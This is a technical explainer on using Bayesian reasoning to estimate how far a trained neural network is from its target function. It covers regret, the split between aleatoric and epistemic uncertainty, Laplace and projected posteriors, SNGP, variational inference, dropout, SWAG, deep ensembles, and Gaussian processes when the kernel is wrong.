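# Using a Bayesian reading of neural networks to assess how well a model approximates its target function

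## Target functions, posteriors and the two kinds of uncertainty

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match a collection of examples. The examples reflect some true relation, such as the one between a chest X-ray and the presence of pneumonia, and this relation is the network's target function. Nobody can write the target function down, and people know about it only through data. Bayesian statistics still offers a way to estimate how closely a trained network approximates it. The analyst assigns probabilities to many possible functions, then uses the training data to revise them and find the functions that remain plausible. There is some reason to trust the network if the plausible functions give similar outputs, but if their outputs diverge, at most one of the functions can be right and the network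 is probably some distance from the target.

The usual check on a network is its score on a held-out test set. A network that classifies 97% of the set correctly has a low average error on inputs of that kind, but a doctor with one new X-ray needs to know how far the network is from the target at that input. This also matters to AI safety researchers, who train models to judge how good or harmful an action is and then let other systems optimise against those judgements. Error bars could show where a learned judgement rests on little evidence, since an optimiser can easily find actions there that score well but turn out badly.

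### Regret and where it comes from

Two patients can have indistinguishable X-rays even though only one has pneumonia. The target at an input x is therefore generally a distribution over outcomes y, written p₀(y | x). If the outcomes have no noise, this distribution puts all its probability on a single correct output.

A loss is the cost of a prediction once the outcome is in. For numerical outcomes the common choice is squared error. For classes it is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, build on two expected losses at each input. The risk is the expected loss of the model's prediction when outcomes follow p₀. The Bayes risk is the expected loss of the best possible prediction, which someone could make only by knowing p₀. The regret is the difference:

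regret(x) = risk(x) − Bayes risk(x)

Under squared error, the regret equals the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean. Under log loss, it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's distribution q from the true distribution p₀, KL(p₀ ‖ q) = Σ p₀ log(p₀/q), which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), among other papers, calls the regret excess risk.

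The subtraction matters because loss alone mixes error with noise. A model that assigns probability one half to heads on a fair coin loses one bit at every toss, but its regret is zero. However, regret depends on p₀, and most datasets have only one label per input, which is not enough to compute the regret there. Anyone who wants the regret at a new input therefore has to estimate it.

Averaged over inputs, regret splits into parts with different causes. Write R for average risk, and compare the target with the best function that the architecture can express, the function that fits the training data best, and the network that training actually produced:

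R(trained) − R(target) = (R(best expressible) − R(target)) + (R(best fit) − R(best expressible)) + (R(trained) − R(best fit))

The first bracket is the error from an architecture that cannot express the target. For example, a straight line cannot match a curve, however many points one collects. The second comes from finite data, since many functions agree on the training examples and differ elsewhere. The third comes from training that did not find the function with the lowest training loss. It can be negative, because that function may have fitted noise, and an optimiser that stops early sometimes finds one with lower error.

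*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) uses a finer division. It separates the randomness of the training sample from the randomness of the training run (starting weights, order of the data), and adds the systematic bias introduced by regularisation, which is any device that keeps a network from fitting its data too closely. It argues that this bias deserves more attention than the limits of the architecture, because many deep networks can approximate practically any function. It also lists a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use, which can increase the regret at exactly the inputs where a test score is no guide.

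### From prior to posterior

Bayes' rule deals with the shortage of data. With w for the weights and D for the training data, it reads:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The prior p(w) is the probability of each weight setting before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed outcomes if the network with weights w were the target. Their product, rescaled so that it adds up to one, is the posterior p(w | D). The rescaling constant p(D) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior gave to the training data, averaged over all functions. To predict at a new input, one averages the predictions of all weight settings and weights each by its posterior probability:

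p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This average is the posterior predictive. Each weight setting defines a function, so a posterior over weights also gives a posterior over functions. The functions matter here rather than the weights, because two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units compute the same function.

Ordinary training already contains part of this scheme. Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, derives the connection from two assumptions. Suppose each observed outcome yₙ is the network's output f(xₙ; w) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/β, and suppose the prior on each weight is a Gaussian around zero with variance 1/α. Then, up to constant factors,

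p(D | w) ∝ exp(−(β/2) Σₙ (f(xₙ; w) − yₙ)²)

p(w) ∝ exp(−(α/2) ‖w‖²)

Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives

−log p(w | D) = (β/2) Σₙ (f(xₙ; w) − yₙ)² + (α/2) ‖w‖² + constant

The sum on the right is the usual squared error, and the term after it is weight decay, the penalty on large weights that practitioners add to prevent overfitting. Minimising this loss gives the most probable weights under the posterior. Dividing through by β shows that the strength of the penalty is α/β, the noise variance divided by the prior variance of a weight, so tuning weight decay adjusts this ratio. Conventional training keeps only the peak of the posterior and discards the rest, including information about how many quite different functions fit almost as well.

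All these probabilities depend on the assumptions behind them. In *Bayesian Approach for Neural Networks*, Lampinen and Vehtari (2001) include a symbol for those assumptions throughout their statement of Bayes' rule so that readers do not forget them. They point out that a Gaussian noise model gives probability zero to every other shape of noise, and that no finite amount of prior knowledge could justify that much certainty. Dropping the prior does not remove the need for assumptions. They cite theorems by David Wolpert that training data carry no information about unseen inputs unless one assumes something about the target in advance. Non-Bayesian training also makes such assumptions, through the choice of architecture and loss.

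Lampinen and Vehtari credit Wray Buntine and Andreas Weigend (1991), David MacKay (1992) and Radford Neal (1992) with pioneering the Bayesian approach to neural networks. MacKay approximated the posterior by a Gaussian around the trained weights, which Lampinen and Vehtari describe as the first practical Bayesian method for neural networks. Neal drew samples from the posterior by Monte Carlo simulation. Bishop illustrates MacKay's version with 30 points from a sine curve and a network of four hidden units. The variance of the network's prediction is the sum of a noise term and a term for uncertainty about the weights. The error bars widen where there are few points, and the weight term would vanish with unlimited data.

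### Three claims under one name

Authors call a neural network "Bayesian" in at least three senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

In the oldest and weakest sense, the outputs of a classifier approximate class probabilities. The proof is short. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, is log loss averaged over examples. At a given input its expected value is

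−Σ p₀ log q = H(p₀) + KL(p₀ ‖ q)

where H(p₀), the entropy of the true distribution, does not depend on the network. The divergence is smallest when q = p₀, so a network that minimised the expected loss perfectly would output the true conditional probabilities. People call these a posterior because Bayes' rule yields them from the frequency of each class and the distribution of inputs within it. But that posterior concerns the class of one input. It contains no probabilities for rival functions.

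Experiments in Xie (2024), *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network trained on classification?*, show how quickly the guarantee weakens with real samples. Xie drew one-dimensional inputs from two Gaussian classes, so the correct class probabilities could be calculated from a formula. With equal spreads and centres at 0 and 3, the network's output was nearly identical to the formula after 100 weight updates. Xie then doubled the spread of the class centred at 0. This made that class more likely at both ends of the line, so the correct probability curve crosses one half twice, near 1.6 and near 6.4. After 10,000 updates, the network still deviated considerably from the right-hand part of the curve. The two densities imply that only about one example in two thousand falls beyond the second crossing, but the network's output does not indicate that this region is thinly sampled. Mucsányi,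 Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, state more generally that the probabilities from a classifier's output layer capture only noise in the labels, and that uncertainty about the function needs separate treatment.

The posterior over weights described above provides that separate treatment. Here "Bayesian" means that the analyst chooses to treat the weights as unknown quantities and reason about them with Bayes' rule. The conventional network is then one point in a wide distribution. Computing with the rest of the distribution is difficult in practice, so people use approximations.

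A stronger claim is that ordinary training runs from different random starting weights produce each function with a frequency close to its posterior probability. If so, an ensemble of separately trained networks would approximate a set of posterior samples, even without any explicitly Bayesian method. Whether this holds for a particular optimiser and architecture has to be tested empirically, because it does not follow from Bayes' rule.

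### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A predicted probability of one half can mean that both outcomes are equally likely or that the analyst does not know which is more likely. Risk analysts and reliability engineers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, and it remains even when the target function is known. They call the second kind epistemic, and more data could reduce it. According to Paplhám and colleagues, Robin Senge and co-authors brought the distinction to machine learning in 2014.

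Given a posterior, the two parts follow from a few lines of algebra. Write p_w for the distribution that the function with weights w predicts at the input, and q for the posterior predictive, the average of all the p_w. If the function with weights w were the target, the log-loss regret of predicting q would be KL(p_w ‖ q). The average of this regret over the posterior is

∫ KL(p_w ‖ q) p(w | D) dw = H(q) − ∫ H(p_w) p(w | D) dw

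because averaging p_w over the posterior gives back q. Moving a term to the other side gives the decomposition:

H(q) = ∫ H(p_w) p(w | D) dw + I(y; w)

The left side is the entropy of the prediction, which is the total uncertainty. The integral is the average entropy of the individual functions, which is the aleatoric part. The remainder, I(y; w), is the epistemic part. It is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, or how much we would learn about the weights, on average, by seeing the outcome. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) traces the popularity of this split to Yarin Gal's 2016 work.

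The derivation also shows that mutual information is relevant to approximation because it is the regret the analyst should expect, given the posterior. Under squared error, the expected regret is the posterior variance of the predicted mean. These measures are averages over the possible values of the regret, but the actual regret at each input is a single unknown number.

Take a posterior with just two functions, equally probable, and an input where one gives the positive class a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The posterior predictive is 0.5, with an entropy of one bit. Each function on its own has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the epistemic part is 0.531 bits. Now let both functions give 0.5. The prediction is again 0.5 and its entropy again one bit, but all of it is aleatoric. The size of each part depends on the loss; *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) gives general formulas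 for the three most common ones, and for this example they yield:

| Loss | Functions at 0.9 and 0.1: aleatoric / epistemic | Both functions at 0.5: aleatoric / epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 0.469 / 0.531 | 1 / 0 |
| Squared error | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0 |
| Share of wrong guesses | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 0 |

When the two functions disagree, collecting labels at this input helps determine which is right. A single observed outcome moves the odds between them from 1:1 to 9:1, and a few more would leave little doubt. When both functions give 0.5, more labels at this input cannot distinguish them.

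### What posterior spread leaves out

Suppose both functions give 0.5 and the true probability is 0.9. The epistemic estimate is then zero, but the regret is 0.531 bits, as large as the expected regret when the functions openly disagree. Expected regret is calculated by treating each function in the posterior as the target and averaging the results, weighted by each function's probability. This average excludes any target that the architecture cannot express. Posterior spread therefore directly measures only the regret that comes from having too little data to decide between the functions under consideration.

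More data can make the posterior more misleading, because it normally narrows around the best function available to it, and its spread shrinks towards zero whether or not that function is the target. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes variability from data and training, which disappears in the ideal limit, from model bias, which persists until someone corrects the assumptions. *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (2022) shows that a Bayesian version of excess risk captures epistemic uncertainty, provided that the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution.

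Poor training is a slightly different case. With the exact posterior, one could compare a trained network with the posterior predictive and compute the extra regret that the posterior implies for it. In practice, the approximate posterior usually comes from the same training procedure as the network, so a failure common to every run produces no disagreement between runs. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate something close to this with an ensemble of networks trained on an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly, and almost without noise, at small inputs. Regularisation kept the networks from fitting the oscillations. They all erred in the same way there, so the epistemic estimate stayed low. The noise estimate rose instead, because a network that learns its noise level from its own residuals treats systematic error as noise. On such inputs the epistemic estimate is too low and the noise estimate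 too high, and someone who relied on them would conclude that more data could not help.

Alamri and colleagues derive the same gap algebraically. They take a loss that scores the model's simulated outcomes against the true distribution, average it over the posterior, and obtain the familiar aleatoric and epistemic terms plus a bias term. The familiar terms can be computed from the model alone, but the bias term requires the true distribution. *DEUP*, a 2021 paper on predicting epistemic uncertainty directly, estimates excess risk itself because disagreement is a weak measure under misspecification. This requires evidence from outside the posterior, namely outcomes to check the predictions against.

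## How the posterior of a trained network is approximated

The posterior over a million weights has no usable formula, and the posterior predictive averages over all of them at once, so every practical method works with an approximate posterior. Most methods produce M weight settings, each of which turns a new input into a distribution over outcomes. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation, which replaces the integrals in the posterior predictive and in the mutual information with a plain average over the M settings. The resulting epistemic estimate cannot exceed log₂ M bits, so five weight settings can show at most about 2.3 bits of disagreement. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates long trajectories through the space of weights, comes closest to sampling from the true posterior but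 takes too much computation for most networks.

A network can also be trained to output its own variance, without a distribution over its weights. Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) trained such a network to turn points on a plane into images of handwritten digits. Its variance was smallest in a corner of the plane far from any training point, where training had not constrained it. The researchers then placed a Gaussian over the weights and computed the variance of the images under that distribution. This variance was sensible both near the data and away from them.

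### Curvature at the trained weights

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. Let L(w) be the training loss including weight decay, which equals the negative log posterior up to a constant. At the trained weights w* the slope of L is zero, so close to w*

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards in each direction. Because the log posterior is quadratic, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance Σ = H⁻¹. If the loss has curvature 100 along some weight, that weight has a standard deviation of 0.1. Where the loss is flat, the data barely constrain the weights, so the prior determines the width of the posterior.

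Real training rarely stops at an exact minimum, and the Hessian then often has negative curvature in some directions, which would imply negative variances. Most implementations avoid this with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix:

H ≈ αI + Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ)

Here α is the prior precision (one over the prior variance of a weight), and J(x) is the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. Λₙ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For a binary classifier that predicts probability p, Λₙ equals p(1 − p), so an example the network already classifies with probability 0.99 adds very little curvature.

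For a million weights, Σ has 10¹² entries and takes up about four terabytes in single precision, so people usually approximate it. They keep only the diagonal, treat each layer separately and write its block as a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, or restrict the Gaussian to the last layer. Each approximation discards correlations between weights. Even the full matrix describes only the neighbourhood of one solution, and it can differ between sets of weights that compute the same function. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling does change the curvature, and therefore the estimated uncertainty.

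### The linearised network and its effect on confidence

To predict at a new input, one could draw weights from this Gaussian and run the network with them. Linearised Laplace instead replaces the network by its first-order approximation in the weights:

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

This is still a curved function of the input x. Because it is linear in w, however, a Gaussian over weights gives a Gaussian over outputs, with mean f(x; w*) and variance

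v(x) = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

The variance v(x) is large where the output depends on combinations of weights that the training data constrain only weakly. For a regression network, v(x) is the expected regret under squared error, estimated from the approximate posterior.

A classifier needs one more step, because its output is a logit, a number that the sigmoid function turns into a probability. Averaging the sigmoid over a Gaussian with mean m and variance v has no closed form. The sigmoid closely resembles the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian, whose average does have one, and substituting it gives the standard correction:

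p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

A logit of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 if its variance v is zero. With a variance of 10, the effective logit falls to 1.8 and the confidence to about 0.86. With a variance of 100, the effective logit falls to 0.63 and the confidence to about 0.65. The correction never moves a probability across one half, so the predicted class stays the same. A logit of 0.63 with zero variance also gives a probability of about 0.65, so separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty requires keeping v as well as the corrected probability.

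The correction matters most far from the data. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so along a straight line away from the training inputs, its logit eventually grows in proportion to distance. Without the correction, its confidence usually approaches one. The standard deviation √v also grows in proportion to distance, so the corrected logit levels off. Agustinus Kristiadi, Matthias Hein and Philipp Hennig proved in 2020 that a Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough to produce this levelling off. The corrected logit can still level off far from zero, which leaves the confidence too high.

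### Why Laplace samples underfit, and the projected posterior

Laplace samples can give very poor predictions if the network isn't linearised. The DTU researchers compared sampling with and without linearisation on three standard sets of small images with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). The original network, run with the sampled weights, had accuracies of 14.6%, 9.8% and 71.7% respectively, while the linearised network reached 92.6%, 86.2% and 86.3%. People call the original network's failure underfitting, because with the sampled weights it no longer fits even the training data.

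A network with two weights illustrates the cause. Let its output be w₁w₂x, let the only training example be x = 1 with outcome 1, and let training end at w₁ = w₂ = 1. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the output unchanged to first order. The data therefore add no curvature to the Gauss–Newton matrix in that direction, and the Laplace approximation is as wide there as the prior. But at weights 1 + t and 1 − t the original network's output is 1 − t², which is −3 when t = 2. The weights that fit the example exactly lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, while the Gaussian extends along a straight line that leaves this curve. The linearised network outputs 1 everywhere on that line, so it still fits the example with the same sampled weights. A large network has far more weights than training outputs, and hence a huge number of such directions.

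The DTU group's projected posterior keeps only these directions. Stack the Jacobians of all training inputs into one matrix J_D. The matrix

P = J_Dᵀ (J_D J_Dᵀ)⁻¹ J_D

extracts the part of any weight change that alters a training prediction to first order. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance (I − P)/α. To draw from it, one samples a random weight change from the prior, subtracts the part that P extracts, and adds the remainder to w*. In the linearised network, every such sample reproduces the trained network's outputs on all the training inputs, which rules out underfitting. Ordinary Laplace also leaves some variance in the directions that the data constrain, and a diagonal covariance cannot separate the two kinds of direction unless they happen to line up with individual weights.

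At a new input x, the variance is J(x)(I − P)J(x)ᵀ/α. For example, if a straight line w₁x + w₂ must pass through a single data point at x = 1/3, its weights can change only by multiples of (3, −1), and the variance at x is (3x − 1)²/(10α). This is zero at the data point, 0.4/α at x = 1 and 2.5/α at x = 2.

The projected posterior is exact when the network is linear in its weights, the outcomes contain no noise, and the prior is a Gaussian around the trained weights. The third assumption is odd for a prior, since nobody knows the trained weights before seeing the data. The scale of the uncertainty also comes from the prior variance rather than the data. Doubling that variance doubles v at every input, which preserves the ranking of inputs from certain to uncertain but changes the stated probabilities. In real networks, the curvature falls gradually towards zero across directions, so someone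 has to choose a threshold below which it counts as zero.

Computing P directly would mean inverting a matrix with one row per training output, or 500,000 rows for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The group instead splits the data into batches and, for each batch in turn, removes the part of the random weight change that would alter the predictions on that batch. Repeated passes over the batches converge to the full projection. For networks with many more weights than training outputs, each pass takes about as much computation as an epoch of training (one pass through the training data). A companion algorithm estimates v(x) without sampling, using a compressed record of the most strongly constrained directions. The group ran this algorithm on a network with 200 million weights.

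For classification of ordinary test images, the reported figures do not show an improvement. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Approximate posterior | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained network alone) | 0.952 | 0.894 | 0.422 |
| Projected | 0.952 | 0.894 | 0.422 |
| Projected, preserving only the loss | 0.701 | 0.855 | 2.643 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.406 |
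| Laplace, diagonal | 0.934 | 0.872 | 0.465 |

The projected posterior matches the trained network to three decimals, including its overconfidence of about six percentage points. The third row is a variant that needs less computation for networks with many outputs. It fixes only the loss on each training example, so more directions remain free, and it is underconfident by 15 points with a log loss six times as high. The group also reports an expected calibration error of 0.703 for both the trained network and the projected posterior. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among predictions of similar confidence. The reported value cannot be right under that usual definition, because with a mean confidence of 0.952 and an accuracy of 0.894, the average gap can be at most (1 − 0.952) + (1 − 0.894) = 0.154. The better argument for projection comes from inputs unlike the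 training data, where the free directions affect the output more.

The group's other fix keeps the original network but replaces the single Gaussian draw with many small random steps. It recomputes the curvature after each step so that the path follows the curved surface of good solutions. Accuracy rose to 98.7% on MNIST, 90.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 90.5% on CIFAR-10. This supports the geometric explanation of underfitting, because the same curvature formula works once the samples can follow the surface.

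### A Gaussian process on the last layer

Jeremiah Liu and co-authors introduced the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) in 2020 to estimate uncertainty from a single pass through one network. It builds the uncertainty estimate into the architecture. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have similar outputs. Its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, provided that distance in the space where it operates reflects meaningful differences between inputs.

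The hidden layers have to supply that space, and ordinary training can map a strange picture to almost the same internal features as a familiar one. SNGP limits this by capping the size of the weight matrices. In a residual network each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If the cap ensures that g changes by at most a fraction c < 1 of any change in its input, then

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

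so distinct inputs stay apart and close inputs stay close. The last layer then passes the features through a fixed set of random cosine functions, φ(x), and fits one adjustable weight to each. This approximates a Gaussian process. Since the output is linear in those weights, the Jacobian is simply φ(x), and a Laplace approximation gives the variance φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x) with a matrix of manageable size. The confidence correction above turns the logit and its variance into a probability.

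SNGP treats the hidden layers as known. If those layers discard a feature that matters for the target, a posterior over the last layer cannot represent the possibility that the feature matters. SNGP also preserves distances that are, at least to begin with, distances between raw inputs such as pixels, and two images with similar pixels can have different correct outputs.

### Variational inference, dropout and SWAG

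Variational inference turns the search for an approximate posterior into training. The analyst picks a family of distributions r(w), commonly Gaussians with an adjustable mean and variance for every weight, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Direct comparison is impossible because nobody can evaluate the posterior, but an identity gets around this:

log p(D) = E_r[log p(D | w)] − KL(r ‖ p(w)) + KL(r ‖ p(w | D))

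The log marginal likelihood on the left does not depend on r, so maximising the first two terms on the right minimises the last one, the divergence from the posterior. An optimiser can estimate the first two terms by sampling weights. Maximising the expected log likelihood narrows r around weights that fit the data, while reducing the divergence from the prior widens it. When r is the best Gaussian, its inverse covariance equals the curvature averaged over the region it covers, whereas the Laplace approximation uses the curvature at a single point. To predict at a new input, the user samples weights from r and averages the predictions.

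Giving each weight a separate variance ignores correlations between weights, which makes the approximation too narrow. Suppose the true posterior of two weights is Gaussian with unit variances and a correlation of 0.9. The closest uncorrelated Gaussian has variances of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The direction of the divergence contributes to this narrowness, because it heavily penalises placing probability where the posterior has almost none but barely penalises missing regions where the posterior has some. For the same reason, r usually covers one group of solutions and leaves out the others.

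Monte Carlo dropout requires much less work. Dropout switches off random hidden units at each training step to prevent overfitting. Practitioners normally disable it after training, but Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on, run the same input through the network many times and use the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. They justified this as variational inference with an unusual family r, in which each random pattern of switched-off units counts as one setting of the weights.

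The dropout rate, however, controls much of the spread. If a unit that contributes wx to the output is dropped with probability p, and its contribution is divided by 1 − p when it is kept, the contribution has mean wx and standard deviation |wx|√(p/(1 − p)), which is a third of |wx| at p = 0.1. With unlimited data the posterior would settle on one value of w, but this spread would remain unless w or p changed. Tuning the rate on held-out data helps with the overall scale, but one rate cannot match the uncertainty at every input.

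SWAG (stochastic weight averaging, Gaussian) estimates uncertainty from how the weights move during training. Once the network fits well, the user continues training at a constant, fairly high learning rate and records the weights at intervals, typically once per epoch. The optimiser works on random batches, so the weights keep moving around a region of low loss. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the recorded weights, using their average as the mean. The covariance combines a separate variance for each weight with correlations estimated from the last 20 or so recorded sets of weights. The user then samples networks from this Gaussian and averages their predictions.

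The recorded weights describe a wider area than the curvature at one point does, but they all come from one region and can show correlations in only about 20 directions. How far the weights move also depends on the learning rate and the batch size, which do not appear in Bayes' rule. The DTU researchers found SWAG extremely sensitive to such settings.

### Deep ensembles and the dispute over their status

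A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five or ten, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The user averages their predictions at a new input and uses the spread of those predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The DTU group illustrated this with 100 networks of 1,741 weights each, trained on the same four points. The networks' curves meet at those points and spread apart elsewhere. An ensemble can contain solutions from distant parts of the weight space, unlike methods that stay near the weights of one trained network.

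The price of that variety is repeated training. Wang and colleagues list batch, masked and packed ensembles as variants that produce several predictions within one model to reduce the cost. For a network with d weights and M samples or members, the usual costs are roughly these:

| Method | Additional training | Additional storage | Work at a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised Laplace, diagonal | One pass over the data | d numbers | One pass and a Jacobian |
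| Projected posterior | Several epochs' work per sample | d numbers per sample | One Jacobian product per sample |
| SNGP | Little, but needs its own architecture | One matrix for the last layer | One pass |
| Variational inference | A full run with random weights | d numbers | M passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if training used dropout | None | M passes |
| SWAG | Some further epochs | About 20 copies of the weights | M passes |
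| Deep ensemble | M − 1 further full runs | M − 1 copies of the weights | M passes |

Researchers disagree about whether a deep ensemble is a Bayesian method. Wang and colleagues note that some researchers, including Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov (2020), view it as approximate Bayesian model averaging. On this view, a method should be judged by how well it approximates the posterior predictive. Weight settings close to each other tend to give similar functions, so five separate solutions can add much more to the average than a hundred samples from one region. An ensemble may therefore approximate the Bayesian prediction better than a formally Bayesian method that covers only one region.

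Critics reply that the ensemble is not guaranteed to converge to the posterior, even with infinitely many members. Linear regression with weight decay is a counterexample. Its loss has a single minimum, so every fully trained member ends at the same weights and the members never disagree, however little data there is, while the posterior still has positive variance. Weighting the members equally is also a problem, because it is correct only if training reaches each kind of solution about as often as its posterior probability implies.

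Modified ensembles can sample or approximate the posterior in some cases. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, the trained members are exact posterior samples if each member's training outcomes get fresh noise and its weight decay pulls towards a random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. Francesco D'Angelo and Vincent Fortuin (2021) add a force that keeps members apart during training, so that the ensemble can approximate the posterior instead of only locating its peaks. Neither result applies to standard ensembles, which use no such noise or force.

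As critics point out, the standard method has no general guarantee, but its predictions may still often be close to the Bayesian ones. When estimating approximation error, mutual information equals the expected regret only if the average is taken over the posterior. An ensemble's disagreement therefore measures expected regret only to the extent that its members resemble posterior samples. How much the members differ from one another depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and its settings, and diversity seems harder to obtain in larger networks.

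## Theory: when posterior variance equals expected error

The spread of an approximate posterior can be misleading if the approximation is poor or the prior does not suit the target. Gaussian process regression removes the first problem because its posterior has an exact formula. Its posterior variance provably equals the expected error when the prior is right, and the gap between the two can be calculated when the prior is wrong. Neural networks with random weights become Gaussian processes as their width goes to infinity, so the same calculations apply to them in that limit.

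### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions f in which the values of f at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Two things define it: a mean function, which is zero here, and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A common kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the functions vary. Function values at inputs one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three length scales.

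Suppose each training outcome yᵢ is f(xᵢ) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and k_x the vector of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs. The posterior is then another Gaussian process, with mean and variance

m(x) = k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x

*Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) derives the posterior mean and variance from the standard rule for conditioning some Gaussian variables on others. The mean is a weighted sum of the outcomes, wᵀy, with weights w = (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x. The variance is the prior variance minus the part that the observations explain.

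Now suppose that the target really is a draw from the prior. The value f(x) has variance k(x, x), its covariance with the outcomes is k_x, and the outcomes have covariance K + σ²I. Expanding the square gives

E[(f(x) − wᵀy)²] = k(x, x) − 2wᵀk_x + wᵀ(K + σ²I)w

Substituting the formula for w turns the last term into wᵀk_x, which leaves k(x, x) − wᵀk_x = v(x). The posterior variance therefore equals the expected squared error of the posterior mean, or its expected regret. This holds for any exact posterior when the target is drawn from the prior.

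The expectation is over possible targets and noise. For a single target, the squared error at x exceeds v(x) about one time in three, because the error is Gaussian with variance v(x).

With ℓ = 1 and a single noise-free observation y at x = 0, the formulas reduce to m(x) = exp(−x²/2) y and v(x) = 1 − exp(−x²). At x = 1 the prediction is 0.61y and the variance is about 0.63. At x = 2 the variance is 0.98, almost as high as before the observation.

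One might object that the target is a fixed function and nobody drew it from anything. For noise-free outcomes, *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* also proves a bound for a fixed target:

(m(x) − f(x))² ≤ ‖f‖² v(x)

The norm ‖f‖ depends on the kernel and is larger for rougher functions. In the example above, some function of norm 1 is zero at x = 0 and 0.795 at x = 1. The model predicts zero at x = 1, so its squared error there is 0.63, which equals the bound. The target's norm is unknown, and the data provide only a lower limit on it. With a kernel like this one, functions drawn from the prior are almost always too rough to have a finite norm, so the bound applies only to targets smoother than those draws.

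### The same variance with the wrong kernel

If the target comes from a different kernel k*, the model still uses the weights w, which are no longer the best ones. Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, gives the expected squared error in this case:

E*[(f(x) − wᵀy)²] = k*(x, x) − 2wᵀk*_x + wᵀ(K* + σ²I)w

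In the earlier example with a single observation at x = 0, suppose the target has a length scale of 0.3 but the model assumes 1. The true correlation between f(0) and f(1) is then only 0.004, so the observation is nearly useless for predicting f(1). The model still predicts 0.61y at x = 1. Its expected squared error there is 1 − 2(0.61)(0.004) + 0.61², or about 1.36, while its posterior variance remains 0.63. Ignoring the observation and predicting zero would give an expected squared error of 1.

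A wrong kernel can also make the variance too large, as it does when the target varies more slowly than the model assumes:

| True length scale | Variance given by the model | Expected squared error | Lowest achievable with the true kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The second column is constant because the formula for v(x) contains the training inputs, the kernel and the noise variance, but not the outcomes. An outcome of 10 at x = 0 would be ten prior standard deviations from the mean, yet the variance at x = 1 would still be 0.63. With a fixed kernel, the variance therefore can't show that the model fits the outcomes poorly.

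The marginal likelihood does depend on the outcomes, so practitioners usually choose the length scale and other kernel parameters by maximising it. One observation is not enough to choose between the length scales in the table, because f(0) has variance 1 under all of them. More observations help if some kernel in the chosen family suits the target.

If none does, fitting the parameters can leave the variance far too small. Rivera simulated very rough targets on a square, observed each at 36, 49 or 100 points, and fitted the smooth kernel above. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 62–76% of the time, compared with 89–95% for targets from the smooth family. Coverage was no better at 100 points than at 36. The fitted model treated fine structure in the target as noise, much as Jiménez and colleagues' regularised ensemble did. Rivera's correction rescales the variance by comparing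 it with errors on held-out data. It raised coverage to 80–92% but made the intervals too wide when the kernel family was right.

*Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) begins with a similar mismatch, in which a target of length scale 1 is modelled with length scale 3. It replaces the usual posterior intervals with confidence regions designed to be robust to the choice of prior.

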